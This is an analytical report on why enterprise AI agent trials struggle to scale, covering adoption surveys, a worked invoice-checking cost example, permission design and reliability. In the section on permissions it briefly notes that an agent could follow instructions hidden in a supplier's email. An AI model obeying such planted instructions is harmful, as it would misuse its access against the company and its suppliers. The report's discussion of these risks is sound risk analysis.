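*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of nearly 6,000 executives, found that over 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity in the past three years. Individual projects may still have succeeded, because a project can succeed without changing company-wide figures. An agent that saves the accounts department the work of two clerks is a success there, but it would not noticeably change the productivity of a firm with 5,000 employees.

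In June 2025, the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. The same announcement included a poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, who were asked how much their organisations had invested in agents, not whether they had cancelled any projects. Some later coverage merged the forecast with the poll. AlgeriaTech (2026), for example, presents the 40% as the result of polling more than 3,400 organisations that had invested in agents, although 8% of those polled said their organisation had invested nothing and another 31% were waiting or unsure.

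The forecast still has a year to run. A Gartner analyst quoted in The National CIO Review's *Gartner* (2026) described 2026 as the year "we start pruning the AI garden", while McKinsey's figures show agents spreading in large companies. Both can be true, because a company that cancels four of its ten trials and expands the other six would fit Gartner's forecast and count as scaling agents in McKinsey's survey. Cancelling 40% of early experiments might be sensible if the trials were cheap and the company learned which ones to keep.

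### An invoice agent, from 200 invoices to 20,000

A successful trial can hide how much human work the agent will need later. Suppose a wholesaler receives 20,000 invoices a month. A clerk spends eight minutes on each one, comparing it with the order and the delivery record, assigning it to the right account and approving the payment. The company tries an agent on 200 invoices, then uses it in one office, then everywhere. A clerk checks every invoice and spends 15 minutes correcting each mistake. The numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any agent whose work people check.

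| Stage | Invoices a month | Time per check | Agent's error rate | Checking and correcting | Same work without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 200 | 2 minutes | 5% | 9 hours | 27 hours |
| One office | 2,000 | 2 minutes | 5% | 92 hours | 267 hours |
| Whole company | 20,000 | 3 minutes | 10% | 1,500 hours | 2,667 hours |

In the trial, one experienced clerk can do the checking in just over a day, but across the whole company it takes ten full-time employees. The checking grows faster than the number of invoices because the trial used ten large suppliers with tidy invoices, while the full set includes hundreds of small ones that send scans, handwritten notes and bills in other currencies. The agent makes more mistakes on these, and the checkers need longer because they don't know every supplier. The agent still saves 44% of the work, but this is less than the 66% expected from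 the trial.

The wholesaler could reduce this work by checking fewer invoices. Pan and colleagues found teams that have a second model score each output, send the low-scoring ones to experts and check a random sample of the rest. Suppose the wholesaler's system flags 4,000 invoices, which contain 1,500 of the 2,000 mistakes. Clerks check all of these and a random 320 of the others. Their work falls from 1,500 hours a month to about 590, which takes four employees instead of ten, but about 490 mistakes a month go unnoticed. If a clerk costs $30 an hour, this saves money only if an unnoticed mistake costs less than about $55 on average.

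Even this assumes that clerks catch every mistake they see, which the experiments on human reviewers suggest is far too generous.

### Why the agent is hard to expand

The wholesaler also has to find the ten checkers. They need to be able to process the invoices themselves, and the company may have planned to pay for the agent by employing fewer people with that skill. About 18% of UK businesses with 100 to 249 employees told the ONS that a lack of expertise had prevented or delayed their use of AI.

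Some of what the clerks know isn't written down. One supplier always sends two invoices for a single order, and the clerks know that the second isn't a duplicate, but the agent rejects it. Someone can add a rule for that supplier, but with hundreds of suppliers, the company discovers most of the missing rules through complaints. Records that exist may be wrong or inaccessible. In ChapsVision's survey, 38% of leaders struggled with data that didn't update, and 31% with data split between separate systems. ChapsVision sells software for searching company data, so it has a reason to emphasise this problem.

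Companies designed their permissions for employees, and these often don't suit agents. A clerk may be able to open far more records than she needs, because the company trusts her judgement and she could lose her job for misusing them. An agent with the same login can read thousands of records in an hour, and it might follow instructions hidden in a supplier's email. Companies also divide tasks to prevent fraud, for example by not letting the person who adds a supplier approve its payments. An agent that works for both departments could end up with both powers. Giving the agent separate, narrower permissions solves this, but someone has to work out what it needs for each task, and an agent with too few permissions can't finish its work.

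Old software can limit an agent to part of a job. The wholesaler's accounting system may have no way for another program to enter a payment. Or it may share its records only once a night, so the agent works from yesterday's data and could pay an invoice that a clerk has already paid this morning. In five of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, connecting the agent to older systems and their security rules restricted what it could do or where the team could use it. Replacing the accounting system would help, but it might cost more than the agent could save.

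Tests may also fail to predict mistakes in new offices. The wholesaler can learn little from the trial's invoices about suppliers the trial didn't include. Pan and colleagues found that 15 of their 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers. Many relied on feedback from users, which can be slow. The wholesaler may not hear about an underpayment until the supplier complains two months later, and by then the agent may have made the same mistake hundreds of times.

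An agent that works can stop working when its model changes. Developers write an agent's instructions to suit one model, and a newer model might format dates differently or ask for confirmation where the old one went ahead. One team that Pan and colleagues studied had to keep old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade would have broken its agent. An organisation has to retest each agent when its model changes, so the work grows as it adds agents. If the wholesaler has 30 different agents and their models change four times a year, it has to run 120 rounds of tests a year.

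Costs are hard to predict because a simple invoice may take the agent five steps and a disputed one 50. The teams in Pan and colleagues' study considered these running costs negligible compared with the pay of doctors and senior engineers, but an agent can save much less on an invoice. The clerk's eight minutes cost $4, and checking and correcting the agent's work costs $2.25 per invoice when clerks check every one, so the company loses money if the agent itself costs more than $1.75 per invoice. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that operating costs were limiting AI use at several companies in McKinsey's survey. Some organisations can't do this calculation. In a survey of 1,303 people by Gartner (2026), about 11% of organisations didn't know what their function had spent on AI in 2025.

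Finally, a trial usually has an enthusiastic manager who fixes whatever goes wrong. Once the agent is used across the company, IT runs it, finance makes the payments and purchasing keeps the supplier records. When the agent misses a discount because a supplier's record is out of date, each department can reasonably say that the problem is another's responsibility. The company is answerable for the payment either way, but the record stays wrong until someone is assigned to correct it.

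### Agents that passed their tests and failed customers

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August 2026 results of a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, on how far companies trust automated tests of their agents. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 56% already allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were working towards this within a year, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

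A 19-point drop in a month is surprising, and the survey is too weak to show that companies changed their minds so fast. In August, VentureBeat surveyed 140 readers and panel members who chose to take part, and they were not the same people as in July. About 118 of them worked at organisations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. A larger share of the August respondents made the final decision on buying AI (53%, up from 44%), but that alone doesn't explain the drop, because the figure among them also fell, from 88% to 61%.

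The share using OpenAI's testing tools also changed sharply, from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt new tools that quickly, so the groups probably differed in ways the survey didn't measure. The July figure may also have been unusually high, since *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026) gives 66% for June. If the June figure included organisations without autonomous agents, the equivalent for August would be 47%. August is lower than June either way, which is slightly better evidence of growing caution than the drop from July alone.

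The survey also found that 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the past year. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how often releases fail, because the figure also depends on how many releases each organisation makes. A company that makes 1,000 releases a year, each with a 0.1% chance of such a failure, has a 63% chance of at least one. A company that makes ten releases would need a failure rate of about 9% per release to reach 61%. The survey result is consistent with either rate, but the two call for very different amounts of human review.

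When asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most, 30% of the August respondents chose human review and 21% chose automated testing. The July figures were almost the same, so the apparent loss of trust in automated tests had little effect on spending plans.

### Is the technology or the organisation to blame?

Some people think companies already have good enough agents but don't know how to use them. An opinion piece in Verdict argues that agents lack shared context, suitable permissions and clear owners, and that supplying these would increase trust in the agents. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) similarly concludes that the benefits will probably depend on redesigning how work is done, which Deloitte sells advice on.

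Others say the agents themselves are the obstacle. Ellison cites an Amazon research director and Princeton researchers who see reliability as the main constraint. When Gartner made its 2025 forecast, its analyst Anushree Verma said models were not mature enough to pursue complex business goals on their own or follow nuanced instructions over time. That was 18 months ago, and models have improved a great deal since.

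Both sides can use the same evidence. According to Fortune (2025), only 6% of companies in a survey of 603 leaders fully trusted agents to run core business processes, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Verdict treats the 6% as a sign that companies haven't given agents the right conditions. But a company that withholds full trust from an agent that fails one task in three is being careful. In a Gartner (2025) survey of marketing technology leaders, 45% of those with agents said that vendors' products fell short of the promised performance. Half of all the leaders surveyed said their own organisations lacked the technical systems and data that agents need. Some of them may have reported the same problem in both answers, since bad customer records can make a good agent perform poorly.

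Comparing organisations that use the same models separates the causes better. OpenAI's own staff run far more agents at once than outside users of the same coding tool. Small companies can rent the same models as large companies, but McKinsey found growth only in the latter. The organisation must therefore matter, though large companies also have more repetitive work, which makes agents more worthwhile.

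Comparing different models in the same setting shows that the technology matters too. Of the business tasks in Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 completed far more without a single failed attempt than Kimi-K3 did. A company that switched to the more consistent model could leave many more tasks unchecked without reorganising anything.

Agents do sometimes work at scale. About a quarter of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey served from tens of thousands to more than a million users a day. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an assistant built on OpenAI's models was doing the work of 700 customer service employees. A year later Klarna began recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs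 in July 2025 after introducing an automated voice system, then withdrew the cuts the following month. The bank had said the system was reducing calls, but the staff union said calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In both cases the technology had limits, but managers had also underestimated how much human work would remain.

Organisational problems seem to better explain why trials never reach production, while unreliability seems to better explain why companies closely supervise the agents they deploy. If the wholesaler's agent never made a mistake with the information it had, the company could stop checking 20,000 invoices a month. But the agent still wouldn't know about the supplier that sends two invoices, and it still couldn't enter payments in the old accounting system. If the company instead kept the same agent but fixed its records, permissions and software,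 the agent would make fewer mistakes, but people would still have to look for the rest. This distinction would explain why Pan and colleagues, who mostly studied teams that had already deployed an agent, found reliability to be the main challenge.

In Canada, 40% of businesses said that AI was not relevant to them, while 13.4% named security or privacy as a barrier and 10.6% named cost. Businesses with 100 or more employees are more likely to use AI than Canadian businesses as a whole, and 30% of them were worried about security and privacy.
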